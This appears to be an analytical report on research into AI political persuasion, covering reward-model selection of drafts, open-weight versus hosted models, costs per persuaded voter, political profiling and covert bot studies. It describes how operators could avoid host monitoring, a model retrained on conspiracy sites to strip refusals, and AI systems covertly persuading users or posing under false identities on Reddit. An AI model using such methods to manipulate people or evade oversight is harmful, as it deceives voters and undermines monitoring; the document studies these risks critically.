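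In the later experiments, each time the participant wrote a message, the scoring model rated 12 or 20 drafts as possible next replies in the conversation. For example, a participant might say that a congestion charge would hurt people on low incomes. The drafts might include a repeated claim that the charge reduces pollution, a question that doesn't address the objection, and an explanation that most of the city's poorest households have no car. If listeners in the training conversations had tended to change their views when a reply answered their objection with a relevant fact, the explanation would get the highest score.

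A simple formula shows when this helps. Suppose that the drafts' true persuasive effects follow a bell curve with standard deviation *s*, and that the reward model's scores have a correlation *r* with those effects. Choosing the best-scoring of *k* drafts then beats choosing one at random by an average of

*gain = r × s × m(k)*,

where *m(k)* is the expected maximum of *k* random draws from a standard bell curve. It is about 1.63 for 12 drafts and 1.87 for 20. If drafts typically differed by 1 point and the scores had a correlation of 0.3 with the truth, choosing from 12 would gain about half a point on that turn. Going from 12 drafts to 20 would add only 15 per cent to the gain. Better scoring or more varied drafts would help more.

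The formula also fits the researchers' suggested explanation for why hosted models gained less. Extensive post-training may make a model's drafts similar, so picking the best one with the reward model gains little. Small models probably produce more poor drafts. If their main weakness is unreliability, as the study of single messages suggests, filtering out those drafts should help them a great deal.

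| Model | Experiment | Without reward model | With reward model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B (open-weight) | Second | 5.93 | 8.97 |
| Llama 3.1 405B (open-weight) | Second | 7.64 | 9.76 |
| GPT-4o, August 2024 | Second | 8.55 | 8.40 |
| GPT-4.5 | Second | 11.44 | 11.50 |
| GPT-4o, August 2024 | Third | 8.62 | 8.89 |
| Grok-3 | Third | 9.05 | 9.66 |
| GPT-4o, March 2025 | Third | 11.76 | 12.74 |

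Post-training made Llama 3.1 8B about 3 points, or 51 per cent, more persuasive, which is the source of the widely quoted claim that post-training can increase persuasiveness by up to 51 per cent. It then matched the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. The University of Oxford's *Study reveals how conversational AI can exert influence over political beliefs* (2025) quotes Hackenburg as saying that very small models "can be fine-tuned to be as persuasive as massive, proprietary AI systems". That is true of some proprietary systems, but GPT-4.5 was still about 2.5 points ahead in the same experiment, and the March 2025 version of GPT-4o did better still in the next one.

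The starting point of 5.93 may also be low, because the researchers took the raw version of Llama 3.1 8B and gave it general conversational training from a public dataset instead of using Meta's own chat version. If Meta's version had started higher, as Alibaba's chat model did, the reward model might have added less to it, although the final result could have been higher.

### More facts, and more false ones

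To find out why some conversations were more persuasive, Hackenburg and colleagues counted checkable factual claims, a measure they call information density. GPT-4o extracted 466,769 claims from the conversations, and a version with web search rated the accuracy of each from 0 to 100. On a sample of 198 messages, its ratings agreed closely with those of two professional fact-checkers.

Instructions that led models to make more claims also tended to make them more persuasive, and each extra claim corresponded to a gain of about 0.30 points. The March 2025 version of GPT-4o made more than 25 claims per conversation when told to use facts, and fewer than ten otherwise. Across all experimental conditions, the number of claims accounted for an estimated 44 per cent of the variation in persuasiveness.

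That does not prove the claims changed people's minds. The researchers assigned the instructions at random, but an instruction to use evidence changes a reply's tone and structure as well as the number of facts in it. The number of claims also explains little of the reward model's success with open-weight models. With it, they made only 1.15 more claims per conversation. At 0.30 points per claim, that would account for about 0.35 points, or a seventh of the gain. The reward model probably also selected more relevant claims, or replies that better answered the last objection.

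Overall, 81 per cent of the claims scored above 50 for accuracy, but the changes that made models more persuasive usually made them less accurate. Instructing the March 2025 version of GPT-4o to use facts lowered its share of accurate claims from 78 to 62 per cent. That version was also 12.5 percentage points less accurate than the August 2024 one. The reward model made the Llama models 2.2 points less accurate. Training them to imitate persuasive conversations made them 4.9 points more accurate, but did not clearly make them more persuasive.

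The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models and helped run the study, offers a possible reason in *How do AI models persuade?*. A model that has to keep producing facts may run out of reliable ones and start using weaker material. If so, the false claims are a by-product of the demand for more facts and do not themselves make the model more persuasive. Two results support this explanation. Conditions with more false claims were no more persuasive once the researchers controlled for the total number of claims. When they told Llama 3.1 405B to make up evidence whenever that would be more persuasive, it persuaded no better than when they told it to use real evidence.

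The second result is weaker than it looks, because the instruction to lie raised the share of inaccurate claims by only 2.5 percentage points. It still bears on the assumption that a persuasive model is about as useful to a liar as to an honest campaign. The model was not clearly less persuasive when told to deceive, so a dishonest user would have lost little. An honest campaign that asked only for the most persuasive system available might spread falsehoods without meaning to. Hackenburg and colleagues estimate that the most persuasive combinations they tested moved people by 15.9 points, and that 30 per cent of the claims in those conversations were inaccurate. Those estimates also cover hosted models, so they are not a forecast of what a model running on a laptop could do.

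A small model is also less accurate. Among models with the same conversational training, larger ones made fewer false claims, and more than 30 per cent of the claims from Llama 3.1 8B were inaccurate. This would matter to a campaign that operates openly and whose opponents check its statements, but it might not matter to a covert one, at least until the errors began to expose it.

### What an outsider would need

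Hackenburg and colleagues conclude that even people with limited computing power could use these methods to get around the safeguards on hosted models. Their experiment makes this plausible but does not demonstrate it, because the reward model that chose Llama's replies was a version of GPT-4o. They had trained it through a service that OpenAI offers to customers, so it still ran on a host's servers. The small Llama model could have run privately, but the conversation had to be sent to the hosted model for scoring at every turn. OpenAI could in principle have noticed this and withdrawn access.

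The conversational model is the easiest part to obtain because anyone can download it. The training data for ordinary conversation and the instructions are also public. An outsider could use the researchers' published code as a guide to write the software that requests several drafts and sends the best one.

Replacing the reward model is harder. A large open-weight model is the obvious substitute, and Llama 3.1 405B was about as persuasive as GPT-4o when it wrote the replies. But predicting which reply will change someone's mind is a different task, and the researchers tested only GPT-4o on it. A model as large as Llama 3.1 405B also would not fit on a laptop, so the user would have to rent or own a server. A much smaller reward model might work well enough, but the results do not show how much of the gain in persuasiveness would remain.

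The data would be the most expensive part. The researchers have not published the raw conversations, to protect privacy, so an outsider would need to collect new ones and measure opinions before and after each. The study's 56,283 conversations averaged nine minutes, so matching them would take about 8,400 hours of participants' time, not counting the survey questions. At £9 an hour, that would cost about £76,000. A national party or an intelligence service could easily afford this, but a lone activist probably could not. A smaller dataset might be enough, especially for a campaign on a single issue, since the study covered 707 issues. If one group trained a good reward model from an open-weight model and published it, others could use it without collecting any data.

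For many purposes, an outsider could do without the reward model. In the second experiment, Llama 3.1 405B moved people by 7.64 points without one, less than a point behind the August 2024 version of GPT-4o, and in the first experiment the two were level. This supports the second premise better than the laptop result does, because using Llama 405B this way requires no persuasion data and no help from a hosted model. But it requires more computing power, so the result applies better to a campaign or contractor with a technical team than to "anyone with a laptop".

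### Training on clicks and on published arguments

Someone who controls a platform can collect evidence of what works without paying survey participants. In 2025 Meta reported testing a small Llama-based model that suggested wording for adverts, in a ten-week trial with about 35,000 advertisers on Facebook. Meta had trained a reward model on records of which adverts people had clicked, and used its scores to adjust the small model's weights. Advertisers with access to this version got 6.7 per cent more clicks per view than those with a version that had only learned to imitate good adverts.

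This is evidence that feedback from real behaviour can improve a small model outside a laboratory, and that the reward model need not run during use. But a click, like a "like", does not show that anyone changed their mind. The 6.7 per cent improvement was also relative, so if 3 in every 100 people clicked on the ordinary advert, 3.2 in every 100 would click on the improved one. Meta's advantage came from its click records, which are not included when someone downloads Llama. A political campaign could gather similar data by running many adverts, though on a much smaller scale.

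In *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion*, Dalmiere, Marchand and colleagues (2026) in Toulouse used a method that needs no platform or new conversations. They began with a copy of Llama 3.1 8B already altered to refuse fewer requests. It still refused an instruction to be more persuasive, so they first trained it on conspiracy websites, which removed the remaining refusals. Next they trained it to imitate arguments from a public dataset from the AI company Anthropic. Finally, they showed it pairs of arguments for the same claim and trained it to prefer the one that had changed opinions more.

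They then had 835 Americans read texts on ten political questions. The texts were either neutral or personalised, and the personalised ones were written by GPT-4 or by the model at one of its three stages. Training on the public arguments made the model 0.30 standard deviations more persuasive than it had been after the conspiracy training alone. The last stage added almost nothing. Hackenburg and colleagues found that imitating persuasive conversations hardly helped, but their models could already hold a sensible conversation. The Toulouse model had just learned to write like a conspiracy website, so almost any training on well-made arguments might have improved it.

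The study also found that GPT-4's texts did no better than neutral ones, which would put a small home-trained model far ahead of a leading hosted one. This is hard to believe, since GPT-4 moved opinion by several points in much larger experiments. Another analysis in the paper gives GPT-4 an advantage over neutral text among people with low, middling and high initial agreement, which is hard to reconcile with the two groups' nearly identical averages. Dalmiere and colleagues did not preregister their plan, which they say was an oversight. Their experiment does show that a small team can train an open-weight model for persuasion using published data, but it is weak evidence about how the resulting model compares with a good hosted one.

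### How far open-weight models trail

All the models in Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments date from May 2025 or earlier, and both open-weight and hosted models have improved greatly since. The gap between them is usually measured by how many months ago the best hosted models performed as well as the best open-weight models do now. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, reported in May 2026 that since January, open-weight models had trailed hosted ones by an average of four months on its index of general capability.

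*How far behind are open models*, a post on the forum LessWrong analyzing 17 benchmarks, estimated that open models trail leading hosted ones by four to six months on tests whose questions are public, but by eight to ten months on private ones. Developers can prepare a model for public questions, deliberately or by accident, so the private tests are probably a better guide to how it will do on new tasks.

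People also quote a gap of four to seven months between open-weight and frontier models, from AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July 2026. That estimate concerns hacking. The institute tested models on security puzzles and simulated network attacks, and it warns readers not to draw conclusions about other abilities. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gives a newer hacking estimate, from October 2026, of six to seven months for GLM-5.3, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai.

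None of these measures persuasion, and there are reasons to expect the gap in persuasion to be different. A slightly weaker argument still persuades some people, whereas a slightly weaker model may fail completely at breaking into a network, which requires a long series of correct steps. Persuasiveness also depends heavily on post-training, and a newer or more capable model is not always more persuasive. For example, an updated GPT-4o beat both GPT-4.5 and Grok-3. In the first of Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments, Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta released in July 2024, matched OpenAI's August version of GPT-4o. By the following March, OpenAI had gained a lead of about 3 points by changing its post-training.

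These estimates also compare the best open-weight models with the best hosted ones, and the best open-weight models are now far too large to run on a laptop. A model small enough for a laptop will be further behind. But someone planning a campaign can use any model that persuades well enough, even if it lags behind the newest hosted system. The versions of Llama that roughly matched GPT-4o have been available to download since 2024, and Meta cannot recall the copies.

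## How targeted persuasion is produced at scale, and what it costs

A persuasive model is only one part of a campaign. The sender also has to learn about the people it wants to reach, get messages to them and find out whether the messages worked. The third premise requires all of this to work for large numbers of people. At most stages a company or regulator could notice or interrupt the campaign, usually regardless of whether the sender's model is hosted or downloaded.

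| Stage | Who could see or stop it | Does this depend on a hosted model? |
|---|---|---|
| Obtaining or inferring a profile | Data brokers, social networks, shops for browser extensions, data-protection regulators | Only if a hosted model does the inferring |
| Choosing the audience and issue | Suppliers of voter files, advertising platforms, regulators | Hardly |
| Writing the message or holding the conversation | The model's host | Yes |
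| Delivering it | Social networks, phone carriers, email services, sellers of advertising, election regulators | No |
| Measuring the response | Advertising platforms, survey companies, and the host if its model reads the replies | Partly |

### Inferring a person's politics

Data brokers, companies that trade in personal information, sell political profiles, but each purchase leaves a record with the broker. A language model can instead guess people's politics from their writing. Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Can Infer Political Alignment from Online Conversations*, tested this on 3,511 members of the site Debate.org who had stated their party, and on about 2,000 Reddit users. They gave GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 8B each person's posts and asked whether the writer leaned Republican or Democratic. They report F1 scores, which combine the share of guesses that are correct with the share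 of each party's supporters that the model identifies. Random guessing would score about 0.5 here, and perfect guessing 1.

Using only posts outside the politics category, GPT-4o scored 0.685 on Debate.org and 0.799 on Reddit. Each sample was split almost evenly between the two parties, so the model assigned roughly seven or eight people in ten to the correct party. It did best when the researchers counted only the texts for which it reported the most confidence. It scored nearly as high on debates about religion (0.742) as on debates about politics (0.750), and lower on sport, fashion and films. Mentions of Tesla or Taylor Swift also made the model more confident. Lee and colleagues repeated the test after removing posts that looked political, and the models still did well.

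Llama 3.1 8B, which anyone can run privately, was weaker than GPT-4o. On single texts, it scored slightly lower on Debate.org (0.619 against 0.647) and further behind on Reddit (0.534 against 0.624). It still generally matched or beat older methods that need thousands of labelled examples.

These people were easy to classify, though. The Debate.org members had chosen to declare a party, and the Reddit users came from two partisan forums where other members had approved of their comments. Neither sample included independents or people who rarely vote, who may be the ones a campaign most wants to find. Tailoring a message to a false profile can also make it less persuasive.

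The adverts people see may also reveal something about them. Meta stopped letting advertisers target people by political belief in 2022, but its software still learns who responds to what. Baiyu Chen, Tag and colleagues (2025), in *When Ads Become Profiles*, gave Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash the adverts that 891 Australian Facebook users had seen, more than 435,000 views in all. The model picked the right party preference from five options for 40 to 42 per cent of the users. Baiyu Chen and colleagues compare this with about 20 per cent for guesses drawn at random from national voting patterns. But 37 per cent of this sample preferred Labor, so answering "Labor" every time would have done nearly as well. The model did beat that rule on a score that counts every party equally, so the adverts contained a little political information. The model was better at guessing age, with an average error of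 less than one age bracket.

Analysing one browsing session cost $0.0018. The volunteers in this study had installed a browser extension that recorded their adverts, and a dishonest ad blocker or coupon finder could do the same without leaving a record at a data broker or at Facebook. The extension store that approved it might catch it, and so might the company hosting the model. But a request to describe the likely viewer of some adverts looks much like ordinary market research, so running the model privately would probably not make the scheme much harder to detect.

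Once the sender has profiles, they decide whom to contact and about what. Companies that supply voter files (lists of registered voters, often with added personal details) and advertising tools can see who uses them. A downloaded model could help sort the names, but a spreadsheet could too. Someone who wants to argue in public forums can skip this stage and go where people are already discussing the issue.

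### Writing in character

A model's host is the outsider best placed to notice a campaign while it is writing its messages, but a downloaded model has no host. In *AI Propaganda factories with language models* (2025), Olejnik, a researcher at King's College London, tested whether models that run on one computer are good enough for this work. The test used three open-weight models with 24 to 30 billion parameters and Gemini Nano, a small model that Google builds into its Chrome browser. All four ran on a powerful laptop.

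Each model was told to write as eight invented people, defined by their ideology, style, tone and attitude to the discussion. One was far right, aggressive, sarcastic and inclined to disagree. The models answered 180 posts from ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people invite others to argue with them, replying either to the post itself or to the comment that had changed the poster's mind. They wrote 11,520 replies and never refused.

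Qwen3, one of the four models, then scored every reply from 1 to 5 for how well it fitted the character. All four models averaged about 4, and scores varied more by character than by model. Arguing made the characters more extreme. Qwen3 rated between 42 and 64 per cent of the far-left and far-right characters' replies to the original post as extreme, depending on the model, compared with between 69 and 85 per cent of their replies when they had to rebut a comment.

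These scores measure the consistency of the output, not its effect on people. Nobody read the replies to judge whether they were convincing or could pass as human. Qwen3 scored its own replies along with those of the other models, and it was given the character each reply was supposed to come from. Olejnik concludes that influence operations can now run end to end on ordinary hardware, but tested only the writing and the scoring. A working operation would also need other components that Olejnik lists: a memory for each account, a way to decide when to post, and a way to get past a platform's checks. The results do show that an operator can get small models to write political messages in character, in bulk, without a refusal.

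Olejnik also suggests that this consistency could help investigators, because an account that keeps exactly the same stance and tone everywhere may be automated. That might work, but many real people repeat the same opinions in the same tone for years, and the study had no human accounts for comparison.

A host's supervision has gaps too. Goldstein, Sastry and colleagues (2023) pointed out in *Generative Language Models and Automated Influence Operations* that political actors increasingly hire outside firms to run influence campaigns, and that some of these firms look like ordinary marketing or public-relations companies. Such a firm has legitimate uses for a language model, so it would probably get access even to a restricted one.

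### Delivering messages and reading the replies

Campaigns in the 2026 American midterms used AI to exchange text messages with voters. NPR's *Getting campaign text messages ahead of midterms?* (2026) describes companies that train bots to sound like a candidate and talk to thousands of people at once. One of them, Akillion, lets clients run their own models. According to CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI*, campaigns were trying AI texting to hear from more voters, and sometimes to persuade them.

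A phone carrier has to deliver text messages no matter which model writes them. It can see how many messages a number sends, and can block the number. A social network can see when its accounts post, where they connect from and which ones act together. An encrypted service such as WhatsApp cannot read the messages, but it can notice an account that contacts thousands of strangers. In *AI Propaganda Factories* (2025), a summary for general readers, Olejnik notes that an operator can swap one model for another in an afternoon, whereas servers, scheduling software and the networks that disguise an operation's location are harder to replace. Investigators can track an operation through its infrastructure and account activity without help from the model's host.

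Posing as a person also makes a bot less persuasive. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, AI systems normally wrote 294 words per message and answered within a second. The researchers then limited them to the length and speed of champion debaters, about 55 words after a minute and a half. The AI's effect on opinion fell by 4.2 points, to the level of debaters who had trained against it, and the number of factual claims per conversation fell from about 37 to 12. A bot that pretends to be a neighbour in a discussion group has to accept similar limits. Text messaging would also limit its length, even if the campaign disclosed that it was using AI.

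The bots that NPR describes record what each voter wants, and campaigns use the answers to plan later messages. A company that hosts the model could read these exchanges, but a campaign that runs its own model keeps them private, except for whatever the carrier or platform can see. To find out whether it changed anyone's mind, a campaign still has to survey people.

### The price of a persuaded voter

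*A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (Zhongren Chen, Kalla and colleagues, 2025) gives the best-known estimate of what AI persuasion costs. The study included two experiments with 10,417 people. In the first, one group watched a three-minute video of a teacher arguing that undocumented immigrants should pay the lower college fees that states charge their own residents. Two other groups discussed the subject with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which posed as a human with one group and told the other it was an AI. A fourth group watched an unrelated video. The teacher's video and the chatbot conversations changed opinions by about the same amount, both immediately and five weeks later, and it made no difference whether the chatbot said it was an AI.

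The second experiment added two issues: which toilets transgender people may use, and whether to keep the federal minimum wage at $7.25 (keeping it there is a conservative position). The video did about as well as the chatbot, or slightly better.

To estimate costs from these results, Zhongren Chen and colleagues assumed that either method, under survey conditions, would leave five more people in every hundred supporting the policy a month later. They then estimated the cost of reaching the public with each method. For the chatbot, they tried three ways of finding people: an advert on Meta's platforms inviting users to chat, a similar advert that offered $1, and Prolific, a website where people take surveys for money.

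| Method | Cost of each view or conversation | Share assumed persuaded | Cost per persuaded voter |
|---|---|---|---|
| YouTube advert that viewers cannot skip | $0.05 | 1 in 2,000 | $100 |
| Chatbot, through an advert on Meta | $3.68 | 1 in 20 | $74 |
| Chatbot, through an advert offering $1 | $2.64 | 1 in 20 | $53 |
| Chatbot, through Prolific | $2.39 | 1 in 20 | $48 |

*Are AI chatbots a threat to democracy?* (Hedrih, 2026) gives the range as $48 to $75 in the version published in the *Journal of Experimental Political Science*.

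The chatbot looks cheaper mainly because of how the researchers adjusted for the difference between a survey and real life. They asked 12 academics and campaign professionals how much of the video's effect would remain if it ran as a YouTube advert. The median answer was 14 per cent, but they used the lowest, 1 per cent, and assumed that the chatbot would keep all of its effect. With the median answer, the YouTube advert would cost about $7 per persuaded voter, far less than any of the chatbots. They also priced the advert at $50 per thousand views, the figure campaign professionals reported, although Google's own figures were between $2.70 and $8.10.

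It is reasonable to treat chatbots and adverts somewhat differently, because a person who chooses to chat is paying attention and someone waiting for a YouTube video may not be. But Zhongren Chen and colleagues acknowledge that people recruited from Meta's platforms engaged less with the chatbot than the Prolific participants did. They also counted a single typed statement as a conversation. Of the 102 people who chatted after the offer of $1, only 73 typed a second statement, and counting only those 73 raises the cost from $53 to about $73. A "persuaded voter" is also someone who came to support a policy, which may not change how they vote. The comparison therefore does not show that chatbots are cheaper than adverts. The figures for the cost of starting a conversation are more useful because they came from real spending, though on a small scale.

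Conventional adverts were easier to scale because nobody has to agree to watch them. YouTube estimated that a month's campaign could reach 42 million people, which would persuade 21,000 voters if the adverts persuaded 1 in 2,000 viewers. Prolific has only about 110,000 active users in the United States, so talking to all of them would persuade 5,500. Meta has a much larger audience, but of the 8,253 people who saw the advert offering $1, fewer than 1 in 100 typed two statements to the chatbot. If that rate held for 130 million American adults, half the country's total, the campaign would persuade 57,000 people, more than the YouTube campaign. But this assumes that strangers would respond to a political campaign as readily as they did to a university.

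Newer models are more persuasive. Zhongren Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, tested seven models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI with 19,145 people and found the models more persuasive than standard campaign adverts. This lowers the cost per person persuaded among those who start a conversation with a model, but it does not make people more likely to start one.

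### The cost of text and the cost of readers

Language models have made political conversations very cheap to produce. The professional canvassers in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* earned £140 an hour, so a typical 14-minute conversation would cost about £33 in wages. With the ordinary online workers, who earned £12 an hour, it would cost £2.80. Computing for a chatbot conversation in Zhongren Chen and colleagues' study cost about five cents. A campaign gets nearly all of that saving from a hosted model, so running its own could save little more.

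Let *r* be the cost of reaching one person and getting them to talk, *g* the cost of generating the model's side of the conversation, and *e* the share of people it persuades. Then

*cost per persuaded person = (r + g) / e*.

For the unpaid Meta advert, *r* was $3.63, *g* was $0.05 and *e* was assumed to be 0.05. Suppose a campaign replaces the hosted model with one that costs nothing to run.

| | Hosted model | Free model, equally persuasive | Free model, a tenth less persuasive |
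|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching someone and getting them to talk | $3.63 | $3.63 | $3.63 |
| Generating the conversation | $0.05 | $0 | $0 |
| People persuaded per 100 conversations | 5 | 5 | 4.5 |
| Cost per persuaded person | $73.60 | $72.60 | $80.67 |

Generating the text accounts for less than 2 per cent of the total cost, so the free model saves at most a dollar per persuaded person. If it persuaded 4.9 people per hundred instead of 5, it would cost more per persuaded person than the hosted model. A campaign that pays for its audience should therefore choose the most persuasive model it can get, whatever its price, unless the host's monitoring adds other costs.

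Keeping people persuaded also costs money. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* reports that the AI's effect on participants had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 when measured again five to ten months later. A decline of that size would multiply the cost per person still persuaded nearly sevenfold, so a campaign would have to start late or pay to reach the same people again. The paper also notes that the number of people who see a piece of online content varies far more than how persuasive it is, so reach can matter more than skill.

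A hosted model is also cheap for someone who posts comments from fake accounts and pays nothing for an audience. Baiyu Chen and colleagues paid $0.10 per million tokens (pieces of words) that Gemini 2.0 Flash read and $0.40 per million that it wrote. At those prices, a reply of 75 tokens, with 1,000 tokens of instructions and context, would cost about a hundredth of a cent, and a million of these replies would cost about $130. Creating the accounts and keeping them from being banned would almost certainly cost more. Saving money is therefore a weak reason for such an operator to run a model privately. A stronger reason is that no host could then see the million replies or connect them to one customer.

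## Do laboratory effects carry over to elections and public debate?

Leading AI models now change people's opinions more than expert human persuaders do when people have agreed to complete the conversation. In more ordinary settings the measured effects are mostly much smaller, largely because few people start such a conversation or stay in it. The third premise therefore holds only in part. Campaigns can already produce and deliver AI persuasion in bulk, but there is little evidence yet that it changes many votes.

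### Models against expert persuaders

The strongest laboratory evidence comes from *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, which reports four preregistered experiments run between October 2025 and May 2026, with 18,978 text conversations involving 6,923 people. In the first three experiments, each participant rated one of ten British policy proposals, discussed it with an AI or a human for a median of 14 minutes, and rated it again. The researchers did not tell participants which kind of partner they had. A control group chatted with an AI about a non-political topic.

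| Human persuaders | Their effect, in points | AI's lead over them, in points |
|---|---|---|
| 132 ordinary online workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| 87 top performers from a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| 19 professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| 56 elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |

All of the debaters had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. They chose the issues, were paid for about eight hours of research, and earned a larger bonus the better they did relative to the AI. Later, 43 of them returned for eight hours of coaching, in which they practised against the AI and could see what it would have written at any point in their old conversations. After the coaching, they moved opinion by 9.7 points, which was not clearly more than before, and the AI still moved it 4.1 points more than they did.

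The AI's lead over the coached debaters disappeared only when the researchers limited the AI to the debaters' message length and speed. The difference was then 0.0 points (95 per cent interval −1.7 to 1.6). The AI's advantage therefore depends on people reading one long message after another.

Participants were poor at recognising false claims. Whether they felt that their partner had lied or made things up was almost unrelated to the share of false claims in the conversation. Among people who began by opposing a proposal, 48 per cent of those who talked to the AI ended up supporting it, compared with 24 to 34 per cent of those who talked to the various groups of humans. Scepticism therefore seems to give little protection to people who are already listening.

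In the fourth experiment, participants talked to Claude Opus 4.6 or to one of 18 canvassers from a firm that had raised funds for Save the Children for seven years, and could then give the charity any part of a £1 bonus. The AI raised the average donation by 21.3 pence over the control group, and the canvassers raised it by 6.6 pence. The AI's effect was more than three times as large, but the ratio between total donations was smaller because the totals include what people would have given anyway. When the researchers offered participants a new £1 about four and a half months later, neither effect was detectable. Linch (2026), in *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings*, an assessment for the research organisation Forethought, doubts that decisions about fractions of a pound tell us much about larger gifts. The canvassers also worked by text, so participants could not see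 or hear them as they would on a doorstep.

Every AI persuader in these experiments was a hosted model from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google or xAI, so the results do not show whether any open-weight model is as persuasive. Good open-weight models are probably not far behind, given the earlier finding that Llama 3.1 405B matched GPT-4o, but that finding comes from older systems.

### Models against adverts, and before real elections

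Campaigns mostly persuade through advertising, so adverts are a more practical comparison than champion debaters. Zhongren Chen, Kalla and Le compared seven hosted models with adverts in two experiments in August and November 2025. Conversations with the models raised the share of people who supported in-state college fees for undocumented immigrants by 20.3 percentage points, while a video of a human advocate raised it by 13.5.

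On the minimum wage, the models moved 13.6 people in every hundred against an increase. The comparison with the advert is less secure here, because a technical fault showed participants a blank page instead of the advert. The researchers instead used a result from their earlier study, adjusted for differences between the two samples, which gave an estimate of 5.9 for the advert. Claude models were the most persuasive in both experiments, and Grok 4 was generally the least.

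People also spent more time with the chatbots than with the video. The video lasted between 30 and 60 seconds, whereas a typical conversation in the first experiment had seven turns and included 614 words from the chatbot. A campaign that could reach a voter with either should prefer the conversation, but the experiment does not show that chatbots persuade more per minute than video.

Instructing the model to argue with facts, which had helped more than any other instruction in Hackenburg and colleagues' 2025 study, gave no overall benefit here and nearly halved GPT-5's effect, from 20.4 points to 11.0. A prompt that makes one model more persuasive may therefore fail on a later one. The models also argued the assigned side in every conversation but one, so any safeguards their hosts had in place did not stop ordinary one-sided political argument.

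In experiments closer to a real contest, published in *Nature* in 2025, Lin and colleagues had AI models talk with voters before national elections in the United States, Canada and Poland. In *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, Tadepalli (2026) is sceptical of AI's influence on elections but accepts that the models changed minds, with effects several times larger than those of typical political adverts. Zhongren Chen, Kalla and Le point out that this comparison was indirect, because Lin and colleagues took the figures for adverts from earlier experiments with different participants and settings. The elections were real and the stakes were higher than in most studies, but the researchers still arranged the conversations.

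### Covert bots on Reddit

Researchers at the University of Zurich secretly ran AI accounts on the Reddit forum ChangeMyView from November 2024 to March 2025. Posters there award a "delta" to comments that make them reconsider or modify their view, so the forum has its own record of successful persuasion.

According to their summary of the results, *Can AI Change Your View?*, software selected suitable new posts and assigned each at random to one of three conditions. In the generic condition, the models received only the post. In the personalised condition, another model first inferred the poster's gender, age, ethnicity, location and politics from their last 100 posts and comments. In the third, the replies came from a version of GPT-4o that the researchers had trained on comments that had won deltas. For each post, the system drafted 16 replies, a judge model chose one through a knockout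 tournament, and the account posted it after a delay of about 15 minutes.

| Source of the comment | Share that won a delta | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| AI with a profile of the poster | 18.0% | 13% to 25% |
| AI with the post only | 16.8% | 12% to 23% |
| AI trained on successful comments | 9.0% | 5% to 14% |
| Humans | 2.7% | 2% to 3% |

Profiles made almost no difference. If the three AI groups were equal in size, the first two differed by only about two posts. This agrees with the survey experiments on tailoring, and it was a harder test of the sceptics' view because the profiles came from people's own writing instead of a questionnaire.

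The sixfold advantage over humans is less impressive than it looks. The human figure covers every direct reply from anyone on the forum, however hasty, while the AI accounts posted only the best of 16 drafts. Even among users who had already won at least 30 deltas, the personalised AI ranked in the 98th percentile. But the researchers randomised only which kind of AI comment a post received, so the comparison with humans is observational. They also analysed only 478 of the 1,061 posts they commented on, because they excluded posts that were later deleted. A delta can mark a small concession, and people who post on ChangeMyView have asked to hear opposing arguments.

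The researchers did not get consent from the people they experimented on. Some of the bots also used false identities. Linch lists one that posed as a rape victim, one as a trauma counsellor, and one as a black man opposed to Black Lives Matter. The university's ethics committee had approved the study, and a team member reviewed every comment for harmful or unethical content, but comments using these identities were still posted. A reader who takes an argument more seriously because it seems to come from a survivor of abuse has been manipulated, by almost any definition, however good the argument is. The researchers abandoned the study after a backlash.

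Linch regards the experiment as unethical but thinks its dishonesty makes it more informative, because people who use AI for covert persuasion will lie too. That seems right, but the dishonesty also means that the bots' success cannot be credited to argument alone, since nobody compared the same replies with and without the invented biographies. *Can AI Change Your View?* reports that no forum user voiced a suspicion during those four months that the comments came from an AI. GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and the open-weight Llama 3.1 405B produced the generic and personalised replies, so relying partly on hosted models did not prevent the operation.

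### Eight weeks with a slanted assistant

Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested what happens when an AI model tries to persuade people who are using it for something else. They built a general-purpose chatbot that ran on DeepSeek V3.2, an open-weight model, and Claude Sonnet 5, and recruited registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota. Participants first spent four weeks getting used to it by using it for tasks such as planning trips. The researchers then randomly divided 3,160 of them into three groups for eight weeks.

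One group's chatbot was secretly instructed to argue against the user's view of a universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone. It was to do this whenever the subject could come up naturally, but only in passing and at most once in a relevant session. The other two groups used an ordinary chatbot. At the end, one of these two groups also had a single conversation with a chatbot that openly argued against their view, as in a conventional survey experiment.

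The eight weeks of quiet persuasion moved opinion by 0.05 points on a five-point scale, while the one open conversation moved it by 0.49. On a scale from 0 to 100, these shifts are roughly 1 and 12 points. The larger shift is close to the effect that leading models had in the contest with debaters, so these participants were not unusually hard to persuade. In a hypothetical vote on a payment of $1,500 a month, quiet persuasion would have shifted 1 per cent of voters (interval −1.6 to 3.7), and the open conversation 21 per cent.

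Much of the difference arose because too few conversations offered an opening to mention a basic income. Velez and colleagues had expected nearly everyone in the first group to hear about it, but after five weeks only a third had, even though they were paying participants to have at least ten conversations a week. They then added suggested questions about money and an economic news story to the home page, and the share rose to 60 per cent by the end.

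Lack of exposure explains only part of the difference. If the 40 per cent who never saw a mention were unaffected, the average effect on the others was 0.034 / 0.60, or about 0.057 standard deviations, still only a sixth of the 0.36 from the open conversation. A passing remark in advice about a household budget evidently changes opinions much less than a sustained argument does. A side experiment supports this. The researchers paid people to discuss social media with a chatbot that secretly favoured it, so the slant was again hidden, but the subject had the users' full attention. Opinions moved by 0.168 standard deviations, and a good part of the change remained three weeks later.

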